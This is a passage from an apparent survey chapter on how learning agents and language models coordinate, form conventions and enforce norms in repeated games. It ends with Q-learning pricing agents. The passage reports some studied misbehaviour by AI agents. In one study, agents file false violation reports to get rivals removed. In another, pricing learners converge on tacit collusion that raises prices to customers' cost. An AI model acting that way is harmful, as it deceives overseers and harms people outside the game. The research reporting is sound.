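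In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, this term rewards reciprocity. If player 1 cooperates only after player 2 does, player 2's next update will make it cooperate more, which benefits player 1. In Bach or Stravinsky, the same term can reward stubbornness. When the asymmetric game is played once, players 1 and 2 pick Bach with probabilities *p* and *q*. Ordinary learners change *p* at the rate 6*q* − 2 and *q* at the rate 3*p* − 2. If both probabilities start at ½, player 1 initially moves towards Bach at rate 1 and player 2 towards Stravinsky at rate ½. Because player 1 moves faster, player 2 eventually starts moving towards Bach too, and they settle there.

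LOLA adds 3η(6*p* − 2) to player 1's rate and 6η(3*q* − 2) to player 2's. At the same starting point, this makes each player move towards its favourite faster by 3η. Once η is above 1/6, players who have reached the point where player 1 always picks Bach and player 2 always picks Stravinsky stay there, although both get nothing and either would gain by switching. With η at ¼, two players who start at ½ end up in this position. LOLA updates each player as if its partner were an ordinary learner who will give way, but here both players use LOLA.

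Other learning rules can also fail to produce coordination. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), two simulated players of the same type, with no memory of earlier rounds, each stuck to their preferred option, and both earned zero.

Opponent shaping can also determine which equilibrium a pair reaches when only one agent does it. In 2025, Marta Emili Garcia Segura, Stephen Hailes and Mirco Musolesi trained language-model agents to influence partners that were still learning. In several repeated games, these agents steered their partners to equilibria that favoured the agents themselves. One of the games was Chicken, in which the players prefer different equilibria, as they do in Bach or Stravinsky.

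### Tit-for-tat with a welfare function

The second algorithm is *approximate Markov tit-for-tat*, which Lerer and Peysakhovich introduced in 2017. It extends tit-for-tat to games in which cooperating takes many steps and no single action counts as "defect". It works as follows:

1. Before play, the agent learns a pair of policies that maximise the sum of the players' rewards, and another policy for punishing.
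2. During play, it compares its partner's actions with those of the cooperative policy and keeps a running total of what the partner gained from the difference.
3. When the total is too large, it punishes for long enough to make the deviation unprofitable, and then cooperates again.

Stastny and colleagues let the designer choose the welfare function instead of always using the sum. Some of their agents kept the sum, while others used an *inequity-averse* function, which subtracts a penalty for differences between the players' recent rewards. They also made the punishment harsher, so that it minimises the partner's reward.

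One study compared games that have one obvious way to cooperate with games that have several. The first group were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the *Coin Game*, in which a red player and a blue player collect red and blue coins on a grid. A player gets 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Cooperating therefore means leaving the other player's coins alone.

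The second group consisted of the repeated asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky and an *asymmetric Coin Game*. In the asymmetric Coin Game, a "cooperation coin" and a "disagreement coin" appear together. Both players must step on the cooperation coin at the same time to collect it, and one of them gains more from it. Only the player of the matching colour can take the disagreement coin. The players maximise their total reward by always collecting the cooperation coin. A fairer arrangement lets the player who gains less from it occasionally take a disagreement coin.

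Stastny and colleagues argue that no single welfare function is correct, so they gave each pair of agents credit for doing well by any of the welfare functions in the experiment. A pair scores 1 if its play is the best possible under at least one of them, and 0 if cooperation fails completely.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the original Coin Game, agents from separate runs usually cooperated. In the two bargaining games, their scores fell slightly when they had the same welfare function and steeply when they had different ones. The LOLA agents had no welfare function, but in the repeated Bach or Stravinsky their runs settled on different Pareto-optimal outcomes, and pairs from different runs often failed to coordinate. In the asymmetric Coin Game, nearly all LOLA runs ended close to the more equal outcome, so pairing agents from different runs did little extra harm. The risk of failure between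 separately trained agents therefore depends on both the game and how consistently the learning rule picks one outcome.

### Agents that accept more than one norm

Tit-for-tat agents failed for different reasons in the two bargaining games. In Bach or Stravinsky, neither player gains from a mismatch, so the agents did not count it as defection and kept playing as before. In the asymmetric Coin Game, they wrongly treated a partner aiming for a fair outcome as a defector and punished it.

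Stastny and colleagues built *norm-adaptive* agents, which can follow different norms in different circumstances. Each norm consists of a policy for each player, a rule for detecting departures from those policies, and a punishment. The agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions and starts with one. If its partner appears to be following a different one, the agent draws again from the set. It punishes only behaviour that no function in the set would explain.

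These are the scores in the asymmetric Coin Game, where "either" means an agent that accepts both welfare functions:

| First agent's welfare function | Second agent: sum | Second agent: inequity-averse | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Disagreement over principles was very harmful in one arrangement (0.12) and harmless in the other (0.92). The likely reason, given the rules of the game, is that when the player who gains less is inequity-averse, it takes disagreement coins that its partner regards as stolen, and the partner punishes it. If that player maximises the sum, it never takes those coins, so its partner has nothing to punish. Two agents with different principles can therefore get along as long as each agent's principle favours the other player.

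Making one agent flexible raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was. In the repeated Bach or Stravinsky, pairs failed only when their sets had no welfare function in common. If an agent in the same game picks one of two functions at random and picks again after every mismatch, the pair loses only one round on average, whether or not its partner is flexible too.

### The price of flexibility

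A flexible agent always ends up following the norm of a partner that accepts only one. This gives designers a reason to make their agents inflexible. Suppose two companies must decide in advance whether their agents will be flexible or will insist on their favourite concert in the asymmetric game. Ignoring the few wasted rounds, their average payoffs are:

| | Player 2 is flexible | Player 2 insists on Stravinsky |
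|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 is flexible** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 insists on Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each company does better if its agent insists when the other agent is flexible, and is flexible when the other agent insists. This game again has two equilibria in which neither company randomises, and the companies again disagree about which is better, so with flexible agents the designers face the bargaining problem that the agents faced before.

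An agent can compromise by being flexible but favouring its own norm. This helps against a partner that gives in easily, but it slows agreement with a partner that also favours its own norm. If each agent picks its favourite 90 per cent of the time after a mismatch, they match with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18 and waste 4.6 rounds on average, compared with one if each picks either option with equal probability.

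Stastny and colleagues show that some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose that player 1 follows the norm of both picking Bach and player 2 follows the norm of both picking Stravinsky. Player 2's norm is an equilibrium, so player 1 can earn at most 2 against it, the payoff from following that norm. By the same argument, player 2 can earn at most 1. Two policies that belong to equilibria can therefore get at most (2, 1) when they meet. To do better, at least one agent must let its partner profit from departing from that agent's norm, and a partner can exploit that. Equilibrium policies can also do much worse. If each norm prescribes permanent punishment for violations, each agent treats the other as the violator, and they may punish each other forever.

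The experiments made agreement easier than it would be between real companies, because the tit-for-tat agents knew each other's rewards and the designers had written the list of welfare functions by hand. A company negotiating through an agent has an incentive to misstate its rewards. Stastny and colleagues suggest training agents that can discuss which principles to use, but the agents may also disagree about how to settle that discussion.

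### Taking turns

If the players meet repeatedly, they can also alternate between Bach and Stravinsky, which requires neither a coin nor a welfare function. In the symmetric game, each averages 2.5. In the asymmetric one, they average 3 and 1.5, the same as with a fair coin. Unlike cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, turn-taking requires no threats or patience, because each round's plan is an equilibrium of that round. A player who departs from it gets 0 instead of at least 1.

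To take turns, an agent needs a policy that depends on past rounds or the round number. Remembering one round is enough, because the agent can pick Stravinsky after both chose Bach, and Bach after both chose Stravinsky. The agents must also agree on whose preferred option comes first. If they alternate on a fixed schedule but start with different choices, they will fail to coordinate in every round.

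Robert Hawkins and Robert Goldstone studied how people establish such a convention in a 2016 experiment, using a related game called the *Battle of the Exes*. Two former partners take their coffee break at the same time and choose between two coffee shops, one better than the other. If they go to different shops, each enjoys the coffee, but if they meet, neither gets anything. The worse shop was worth 1, and the better one was worth 2 at low stakes and 4 at high stakes. Pairs played 60 rounds at low stakes or 50 at high stakes. In the *ballistic* condition, players committed to a shop at the start of a round. In the *dynamic* condition, they steered a figure across a screen and could change course when they saw where the other was going.

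Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling the formation of social conventions from embodied real-time interactions*, compared these results with a reinforcement-learning model. Its upper layer learns which shop to aim for, given whether the agent got the better shop, got the worse one or tied in the previous round. Its lower layer contains two reflexes, moving towards rewards and swerving away from the other agent, which operate only in the dynamic condition. *Efficiency* is the share of the available reward that the pair collected. *Fairness* is 1 if both players got the better shop equally often. *Surprisal* is lower when earlier rounds make the next result easier to predict. Each cell gives the average for people and then for the model:

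| Condition | Efficiency | Fairness | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic, low stakes | 0.70, 0.45 | 0.61, 0.61 | 0.61, 1.18 |
| Ballistic, high stakes | 0.69, 0.46 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.61, 1.16 |
| Dynamic, low stakes | 0.85, 0.86 | 0.69, 0.69 | 0.61, 1.17 |
| Dynamic, high stakes | 0.84, 0.88 | 0.69, 0.68 | 0.56, 1.09 |

People did better when they could see each other move. When the stakes were low, they often coordinated in the moment, like pedestrians avoiding each other in a crowd. When the stakes were high, they formed more stable conventions, and some pairs alternated almost perfectly.

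The model was about as efficient as people in the dynamic condition, but mostly because of its swerving reflex. Without the reflex, it collected 45 or 46 per cent of the available reward, while two players choosing at random would collect about 50. Its much higher surprisal also shows that it formed weaker conventions than people did, although Freire and colleagues had tuned it to fit the human data. Some pairs of agents took turns, and in others one agent got the better shop nearly every time.

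Other learning models have had mixed success. *The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) reviews a 2018 model in which independent Q-learners settled on fixed strategies, and another in which making agents dislike losses more than they liked gains helped them alternate in the dynamic condition.

### Why a fair total can hide a failure to take turns

Papadopoulos and colleagues argue that the usual measures of fairness and efficiency can't detect turn-taking. Suppose A and B compete for a prize over six rounds. The winning sequences ABABAB and AAABBB are equally fair and efficient by these measures, but only the first is turn-taking. Random play also looks fair over enough rounds, since everyone wins about equally often.

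They therefore devised six measures of how regularly the reward rotates among agents and calculated what random play would score on each. They tested Q-learners in the *Honey-Jar Game*, where two to ten agents compete for one large reward. An agent that reaches the jar alone gets the whole reward. If several but not all agents reach it together, each gets a small fixed share, and if all of them do, nobody gets anything. Ideally, the agents take strict turns getting the whole reward.

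The trained agents scored below random play on all six measures of rotation, even though their reward fairness often looked excellent, at above 0.9. They scored 34 to 74 per cent below random play on one measure and up to 92 per cent below it on another. On this second measure, agents with no memory of earlier episodes did worse as the group grew, from 20 per cent below random play with two agents to 92 per cent below with ten. Agents with such a memory were 76 per cent below random play with five agents but only 10 per cent below with ten.

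Learning made these agents worse at taking turns than agents that learned nothing. One possible reason is that a learner tends to repeat whatever has just been rewarded, so the same agent wins several times in a row. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose Q-learning as a simple baseline, so stronger methods might still succeed. Their results do show that a study of turn-taking needs a comparison with chance. The coffee-shop game needs one too, because agents can reach an efficiency of 0.5 there by tossing coins.

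### Language models as players

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023), in *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4, without training in the game, did not alternate in Battle of the Sexes, even though language models have read about the game and about taking turns. The models played each game for ten rounds, with the options neutrally labelled "F" and "J" and all earlier choices visible. Across many kinds of two-player game, GPT-4 did well in those that reward self-interest and worse in those that require coordination. Against a simple program that alternated, it kept choosing its own favourite. With the payoffs of the symmetric game above, this strategy earns an average of 1.5 per round, whereas alternating would earn 2.5.

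When Akata and colleagues asked GPT-4 to predict the program's next move, its predictions followed the alternation from round 5, or from round 3 when it only observed the game. Changing the labels, the order of the options or the units of the payoffs did not help GPT-4 alternate. When it was asked to predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it alternated from round 6. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), the 2025 journal version of the study found that this prompt also improved coordination with human partners.

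The failure was observed in a model from 2023, and by 2025 results varied by model. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of Claude 3.5 agents coordinated almost perfectly by the end of a repeated Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4o agents coordinated moderately well, and Llama 3.1 405B agents remained largely uncoordinated.

Letting the agents talk did not reliably help them coordinate. In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had pairs of agents play ten rounds, with or without exchanging a message before each one. GPT-4o pairs went from almost complete mismatch to moderate coordination without messages, but improved only slightly with them. Llama 4 Maverick pairs improved a little without messages and got slightly worse with them. The agents also had instructions to be cooperative or selfish, and the results varied widely by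 language, so this is weak evidence that messages do harm, though it does show that being able to negotiate is not enough to produce an agreement.

More recent models coordinate more reliably, at least with copies of themselves. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, Kang (2026) had two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, play each other for at least 200 rounds. Matching choices gave one player a payoff of 10 and the other 7. In all 20 games, both copies chose the same option in every round from 190 to 200, even when Kang switched off the model's reasoning.

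Reaching a particular equilibrium was harder. In another experiment, Kang's prompt described one pattern of play and told each agent to expect its partner to follow it. Agents that chose their moves directly matched the pattern 0 per cent of the time at the end of the game, as did agents that first predicted their partner's next move. A third version matched it 100 per cent of the time. It used the model to guess which of several strategies its partner was following, simulated its own possible strategies against that one, and played the strategy that did best.

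The simpler agents may still have been able to alternate. A pair that always repeated one option would match an alternating pattern about half the time, so a score of zero suggests either that the pattern was a fixed option and the pairs had settled on the other, or that they were alternating out of step. The result does show that predicting one move ahead is not enough to carry out a suggested convention, although it was enough for GPT-4 to follow a program that was already alternating. Kang also proved that agents that learn their partner's strategy and respond well to it eventually play close to some equilibrium, provided that the true strategy is among those they consider, but the theorem does not specify which equilibrium.

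Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average over six games, the models coordinated 62 to 85 per cent of the time. Two of the games were versions of Battle of the Sexes. Another was matching pennies, where good players match only half the time, so even excellent players would average about 92 per cent over the six games. The models were therefore fairly good at coordinating, and the differences between companies were small. But the average does not show how often the models took turns, and a pair that always chose one player's favourite would count as perfectly coordinated.

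Reasoning before answering can make coordination worse. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), four models coordinated well in most cases when they answered directly. When they reasoned first, the second player began to hold out for its own preference, and coordination declined. GPT-4 became more accommodating when it predicted what its partner would do, so what a model reasons about may matter more than how much it reasons.

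The newer models differ much more in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 never cooperated again after a single defection, much like grim trigger, unless they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. Affonso found cooperation rates ranging from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner had cooperated and 4.5 per cent of the time after a defection. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 84 and 0.3 per cent, which is closer to grim trigger. The models knew that each game lasted ten rounds, so a player who reasons backwards from the end would never cooperate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most games until round 9 and never in round 10, while Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round.

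These habits also change between versions. Among OpenAI's smaller models, cooperation fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3. A company that has tested its agent against a supplier's agent may need to test again after either side upgrades. Affonso tested the most advanced models only against fixed strategies, with one game for each combination, so there is little data on how two of them from different companies would settle a disagreement over conventions.

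## Groups of learners with differing tastes: start-up, free-riding and sanctions

Two friends who prefer different concerts only have to agree with each other, but a member of a larger group also has to consider whether enough others will join a convention to make it worthwhile, and whether to let them do the work of maintaining it. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020) studied both problems in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, using a game called *Allelopathic Harvest*.

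In this game, 24 agents move around a grid with 685 berry plants in five colours, 137 of each. An agent earns 2 points for eating a ripe berry of its favourite colour and 1 point for any other. In the standard version, six agents prefer each of four colours and nobody prefers the fifth. Agents can spend time replanting unripe berries in a different colour. They can also "zap" a nearby agent, which removes it from the game for 200 of the episode's 8,000 steps.

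The more berries there are of a colour, the faster they ripen. Suppose for simplicity that a berry's chance of ripening is proportional to the number of berries of its colour, and that agents eat berries as soon as they ripen. Each colour's output is then proportional to the square of the number of berries of that colour, so a field of one colour produces five times as much as an even mixture. In the actual game the chance rises more steeply, so the advantage is larger. Every agent is therefore better off with a single colour, even one it doesn't prefer, than with the mixture. But agents with different tastes disagree about which colour it should be, as in the game Bach or Stravinsky.

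Agents also have little reason to change a single-colour field. Under the simplified rule, an agent that replants a tenth of the field in its favourite colour reduces the output of the main colour by 19 per cent. The new berries produce only 1 per cent of the original output, so the agent would have to like them 19 times as much to benefit. Köster and colleagues prove that single-colour fields are Nash equilibria as long as tastes are not too strong. When they started agents in an all-yellow field, the agents did not replant it, even when all 24 preferred red.

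Köster and colleagues measure how far a group follows a convention by comparing the colours in the field with those expected if every agent planted only its favourite. If 11 agents prefer red, and the groups that prefer other colours have five, four and four members, the expected shares are 46, 21, 17 and 17 per cent. The further the actual shares are from these, the stronger the convention.

### Starting a convention and maintaining it

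Each agent has its own neural network and learns only from its own observations and rewards, without knowing the rules of the game or the other agents' tastes. Köster and colleagues varied both the starting colours and the tastes:

| Field at the start | Agents' tastes | Problem | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | All the same | None | Highest |
| One colour | Four groups | Some get their favourite, others don't | Highest |
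| Five colours | All the same | Free-riding | Lower |
| Five colours | Four groups | Start-up and free-riding | Lowest |

The *start-up problem* is that the first agents to work towards a convention may get little for their effort. Under the simplified rule, changing one blue berry to red in an even field raises red output by 138² − 137² = 275 units and lowers blue output by 273, a net gain of only 2 units. If there were already 401 red berries and 71 of each other colour, the same change would add 662 units. An agent that prefers red gains more than these totals suggest, but agents with other tastes may replant its berries.

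The *free-rider problem* arises once a convention has started to form. An agent that plants a berry gives up time it could have spent eating, while all 24 agents share the extra harvest. Even when every agent had the same taste, they stopped spreading a single colour once it covered about 58 per cent of the field. If the other four colours covered equal parts of the rest, the simplified rule would give 38 per cent of the possible output, and the game's steeper rule would give less.

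Impatience may explain part of this shortfall. The agents had a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a berry 100 steps away was worth 37 per cent of an immediate one, and a berry 500 steps away less than 1 per cent. An agent that discounts this heavily has little reason to put effort into a harvest that lasts for thousands of steps, even if nobody else shares it. A run with a higher discount factor would help distinguish the two explanations.

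To study the start-up problem, Köster and colleagues varied how many agents preferred yellow and divided the rest equally among red, green and blue. The runs fell into two distinct groups. In seven runs, yellow spread widely and the agents ate many berries. In the others, no colour got far ahead and the agents ate few. A large group of agents that preferred yellow appeared necessary for success but did not guarantee it.

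A group can get others to plant its favourite colour without being a majority. In a longer run with groups of 11, five, four and four, each group first planted its own colour. The blue group later began planting red, the largest group's favourite, and the yellow group followed. Total planting fell, probably because agents were undoing less of each other's work. But free-riding kept the populations that started with mixed fields from reaching a single colour.

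The strength of a group's taste mattered as well as its size. A group of eight could shift the field towards its colour against a group of 16 if its members' taste was strong enough. When four groups were the same size, making one colour brighter was enough for it to win. The brightness worked like a focal point because the agents' networks responded more strongly to brighter images, not because the agents reasoned about what others would notice.

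### Conventions as habits

Köster and colleagues use these results to argue that some conventions are habits. Their agents use *model-free* learning, which adjusts estimates of how much reward actions have brought and doesn't predict the consequences of a new plan. Lewis's account requires common knowledge, but these agents can form a convention without explicit beliefs about each other. Köster and colleagues cite David Hume's example of two people rowing a boat, who can find a common rhythm by trial and error even if they don't share a language.

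Habits are slow to change, however. In another experiment, Köster and colleagues trained 12 networks and drew 24 players from them at random for each episode, so the same network could be drawn more than once and the most popular colour varied between episodes. The agents could have done better by switching to that colour each time, but they did not learn to, whereas people who could discuss it might switch after one conversation.

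One objection is that a habit is not a norm. If everyone in a town eats lunch at noon, someone who eats at one has done nothing wrong. *Human and nonhuman norms* notes that some theorists consider *third-party punishment*, in which someone punishes a violation that did not affect them, essential to a social norm. Köster and colleagues reply that they are explaining conventions, not norms. They follow the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, who argues that a convention requires expectations about what others will do, but not about what others think one should do.

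The two may also be closer than the objection suggests. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that simple learning can explain much of how people enforce norms. People tend to like what is familiar and dislike surprises, so they are friendlier to those who behave as expected. This could explain how social pressure builds up behind a habit, but it is less convincing as an explanation of why people think a violator deserves punishment.

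### Learning from public sanctions

The agents in Allelopathic Harvest could already punish each other by zapping, but did not use zapping to support a convention. They established a convention more thoroughly when Köster and colleagues disabled zapping. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) therefore gave agents a way to coordinate their punishments.

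Their version of the game has three colours. Half the agents prefer red, half prefer green, and nobody prefers blue. Agents take on the colour they last planted and may turn grey after eating, so a grey agent is usually a free rider. One zap freezes an agent for 25 steps, and a second soon afterwards costs it 10 points and removes it for another 25 steps. The method, the *Classifier Norm Model*, works as follows:

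1. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, the system records what the first agent saw and whether it fired. All agents receive these records.
2. Each agent trains a classifier, a separate neural network, to predict from the image whether the group would zap in that situation.
3. An agent that zaps earns a bonus if its classifier predicts a zap, and otherwise pays a penalty, which was twice the bonus in the main experiments. It gets neither if it doesn't zap.
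4. The agent learns to maximise its total reward, including the bonuses and penalties, so it also learns to behave in ways that attract fewer zaps.

This can turn a slight tendency into a norm because of how the training data are weighted. Vinitsky and colleagues give encounters that ended in a zap the same total weight as those that did not, even though zaps are much rarer. The classifier therefore tends to predict a zap wherever zaps are more common than average. Suppose agents zap grey agents in 6 per cent of encounters and red ones in 4 per cent, and meet both equally often. An accurate classifier will label grey as disapproved and red as approved, although 94 per cent of encounters with grey agents end without a zap. Every agent then gains a reason to zap grey agents and spare red ones, which widens the difference.

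The comparison agents used the same learning algorithm without the bonus. Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier earned more and raised the average share of the leading colour above 50 per cent. In a second game, agents had to concentrate on cleaning one of two kinds of pollution before apples would grow well. Groups with the classifier again coordinated better and earned more in 10 runs. These earnings include losses from being punished but not the artificial bonus.

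The gains came with a change in whom the agents zapped, not with less zapping. The number of zaps stayed about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game. In the berry game, free riders and agents planting the second most common colour became more likely to be zapped than agents planting the leading colour, so agents had a reason both to work and to plant the leading colour.

Vinitsky and colleagues also tested changes to the method in the pollution game. Agents that learned only from zaps they had seen themselves did better than ordinary learners but worse than those with the public record. The classifier also had to stop learning after 50 million steps; otherwise, the group's earnings rose quickly and then fell. This may be because once a behaviour has disappeared, the classifier gets no new examples of it and stops labelling it as something the group disapproves of.

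Enforcement usually lowers the enforcer's own payoff, so each member would rather leave it to others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) calls this a second-order dilemma and examines it with language models that can give up some of their own payoff to punish or reward each other. The Classifier Norm Model avoids the dilemma because the designer gives enforcers a bonus. It therefore shows how agents can coordinate their punishments, but not why self-interested agents would punish without the bonus.

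### How pointless rules can help

Agents also need practice to enforce a rule well. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*. Groups of eight agents, drawn from populations of 12, collected berries worth 4 points each. One kind was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it, an agent earned only 1 point for each later berry. The delay made it very hard for an agent to work out which berry was responsible.

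The experiment had three conditions. The first had no rules. In the second, eating a poisonous berry was taboo, and the other agents saw any agent that ate one change colour. In the third, a harmless berry was also taboo. An agent that had broken a taboo lost 35 points when zapped, and the punisher gained 15. An agent that zapped anyone else lost 20. With these values, eating a taboo berry worth 4 points brings an expected loss if the chance of punishment is above about 11 per cent.

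Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the poison. With the useful rule they learned to avoid it, because punishment came sooner than the effects of the poison. Adding the pointless rule made them learn faster. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found that in the fourth, fifth and sixth, groups with both rules earned significantly more than groups with only the useful rule. The difference in the sixth period was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

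This happens because agents learn to punish before they learn to comply. When more berries are taboo, agents break the rules more often early on, so they get more practice in recognising and catching violators. They can use this skill to enforce any rule, and better enforcement then teaches the others to avoid the poison. When Köster and colleagues tested agents individually in an empty room, those trained with both rules punished violators more readily and avoided the poison more. However, the designers chose the rules and marked the violators, so the result doesn't show that a group would invent useful rules. It also doesn't show that a group should keep a pointless rule after learning to enforce the others, because the benefit was temporary.

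*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018) gives a different reason for pointless rules. If they take little effort to follow and enforce, they give members more chances to see whether the group enforces its rules. A newcomer can learn this from how members react when someone wears the wrong clothes, before having to rely on them to punish theft.

### Language models and unfamiliar norms

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested whether language-model agents can learn norms from the reactions of others. A group discussed difficult exam questions while following an arbitrary rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble", and answered "No response." to a newcomer that broke it. Newcomers that only remembered earlier discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even with help from a frontier model. Adding a component that inferred rules from examples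 helped, but the results depended heavily on the rule and the model.

Newcomers also copied habits that the group did not enforce, and continued when Wynn and colleagues penalised them for it. A newcomer can observe a habit by watching the group, but to learn whether the group enforces it, the newcomer has to notice what happens to those who depart from it. *NormGym* (2026) found a related weakness in language-model agents, which learned from their own violations but not from other agents' violations or compliance. Further training did little to correct this. These agents therefore missed the evidence that the Classifier Norm Model relies on most.

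Agents can also use enforcement against competitors. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) let agents report violations of written rules in three simulated environments. Half the agents were "bad", and in one version these had learned from unrelated examples of harmful advice and insecure code. When any report removed its target, the bad agents filed false reports against competitors in simulations of social media marketing and chatbot services, and good agents were removed nearly as fast as bad ones. In a simulated fishery, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate, because overfishing by others reduced their own catch.

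Ye and Steinhardt then tracked each agent's reliability and increased the penalty for repeated false reports. For the same proportion of bad agents removed, their best system removed half as many good ones. The Classifier Norm Model has no such protection, because its classifier learns from every zap, including those that agents fire to remove a rival for a berry.

Other researchers separate the content of a norm from its enforcement. The agents in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) infer which rules best explain the group's behaviour and then comply with them. The experiments leave out sanctions, partly because designers can often build the motivation to comply into machines. *Normative Modules* (2024) considers groups with an institution, such as a court or a rulebook, that specifies which actions deserve punishment. Once everyone follows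 the institution when punishing, no one gains by punishing differently. An agent has to learn which of several possible institutions the group treats as authoritative, which is itself a problem of equilibrium selection.

### Whether sanctions select good conventions

Sanctions can help a group reach a convention when it would otherwise have none. *Conditions for the Emergence of Shared Norms in Populations with Incompatible Preferences* models people who gain more from following their own taste than from conforming. Without punishment, different behaviours are likely to coexist, but punishment can lead the group to a shared convention. Such a convention is often an improvement in Allelopathic Harvest, where any single colour is more productive than a mixture.

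It is much less clear that sanctions lead to the best available convention. Groups in the experiment by Vinitsky and colleagues often settled on blue, which nobody preferred. For the same output, a red field would have doubled the reward of agents that preferred red and left everyone else's unchanged. The classifier can't detect this, because it learns how often agents punish a behaviour, not how much the group gains from it. If agents happen to plant blue and punish free riders early in training, the method reinforces both.

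The stag hunt shows the same effect. Suppose each player fines a partner *f* points for choosing a different action. If the partner hunts with probability *p*, hunting earns 4*p* − *f*(1 − *p*) and playing safe earns (3 − *f*)*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Hunting is better when *p* is above (2 + *f*)/(3 + 2*f*). This threshold falls from ⅔ without fines to 5/9 with a fine of 3, and approaches ½ as the fine grows. Fines weaken the bias towards playing safe, but large ones make the outcome depend almost entirely on which action is more common at the start. They also make either equilibrium harder to leave, because a player who switches alone is also fined.

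People can enforce bad conventions too. In *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (2017), Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues had people play a game in which contributing to a common fund reduced both their own earnings and the group's. Contributions rose when players could punish each other, which left the group worse off. This may reflect a social norm, since most participants in a second experiment considered it socially inappropriate not to contribute, whether or not punishment was possible.

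An institution could choose a convention for its benefits and then use punishment to support it, but someone has to design the institution well and persuade the group to accept it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists such institutions for AI agents as a research priority, including reputation systems and bodies that classify behaviour as acceptable or not. The document says it is unclear whether existing institutions will adapt quickly enough.

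## Repeated price competition: learned conventions that raise prices

In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents affected by a convention were also the players who formed it. When firms set prices, the result also affects their customers, who are not players in the game. A convention can therefore benefit every player while harming people outside the game.

Suppose two firms sell similar products that cost nothing to make. A firm that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells 12 − 2*p* + *r* units, so its best response is a price of 3 + *r*/4. If the firms compete only once, the only equilibrium is for both to charge 4, the *competitive price*, and each earns 32. A single owner of both firms would charge 6, the *monopoly price*, and earn 36 from each. These are the profits for the two prices:

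| | Rival charges 4 | Rival charges 6 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm charges 4** | 32, 32 | 40, 24 |
| **Firm charges 6** | 24, 40 | 36, 36 |

With only these two prices, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With all prices available, the best reply to a rival charging 6 is 4.5, which earns 40.5.

If the firms compete indefinitely, the threat of a price war can keep prices up. Suppose both use grim trigger, charging 6 until someone departs from it and 4 forever after. A firm that cuts its price to 4.5 earns 40.5 once and 32 in every later period, instead of a steady 36, so staying at 6 is at least as good when the discount factor γ is at least 9/17, or about 0.53. A price of 5 requires a γ of only 3/11, or about 0.27, because a firm gains less by undercutting it. At γ = 0.4, the firms can sustain 5 but not 6. The folk theorems imply that patient firms have many such equilibria, which still include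 charging 4 in every period. Economists call it *tacit collusion* when firms sustain high prices in this way without communicating.

### Q-learning agents that raised prices

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learners would find such an equilibrium. Two Q-learning agents each chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive price to just above the monopoly price. They remembered only the last period's two prices, so there were 225 possible situations, and each agent kept an estimate for every price in every situation. These estimates included future profits. After charging *p* in situation *s* and arriving in situation *s*′, an agent changed its estimate to

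(1 − α)*Q*(*s*, *p*) + α[profit + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *p*′)],

where α is the learning rate, γ was 0.95 and the maximum is over the next price *p*′. The agents started by choosing prices at random and explored less and less as training went on. Nobody told them how demand worked or suggested that they cooperate.

Calvano and colleagues measured the *profit gain*, which is the agents' average profit minus the competitive profit, divided by the difference between monopoly and competitive profit. The profit gain ranged from 70 to 90 per cent across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration schedule. In the example above, a profit gain of 85 per cent would mean earning 35.4 per period. The gain was 64 per cent with three firms and 56 per cent with four.

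Outcomes varied across sessions. In only 28 per cent of one representative set of 1,000 sessions, both agents settled on the same constant price. In the others, they charged different prices, cycled through several, or both.

### Why one agent was forced to cut its price

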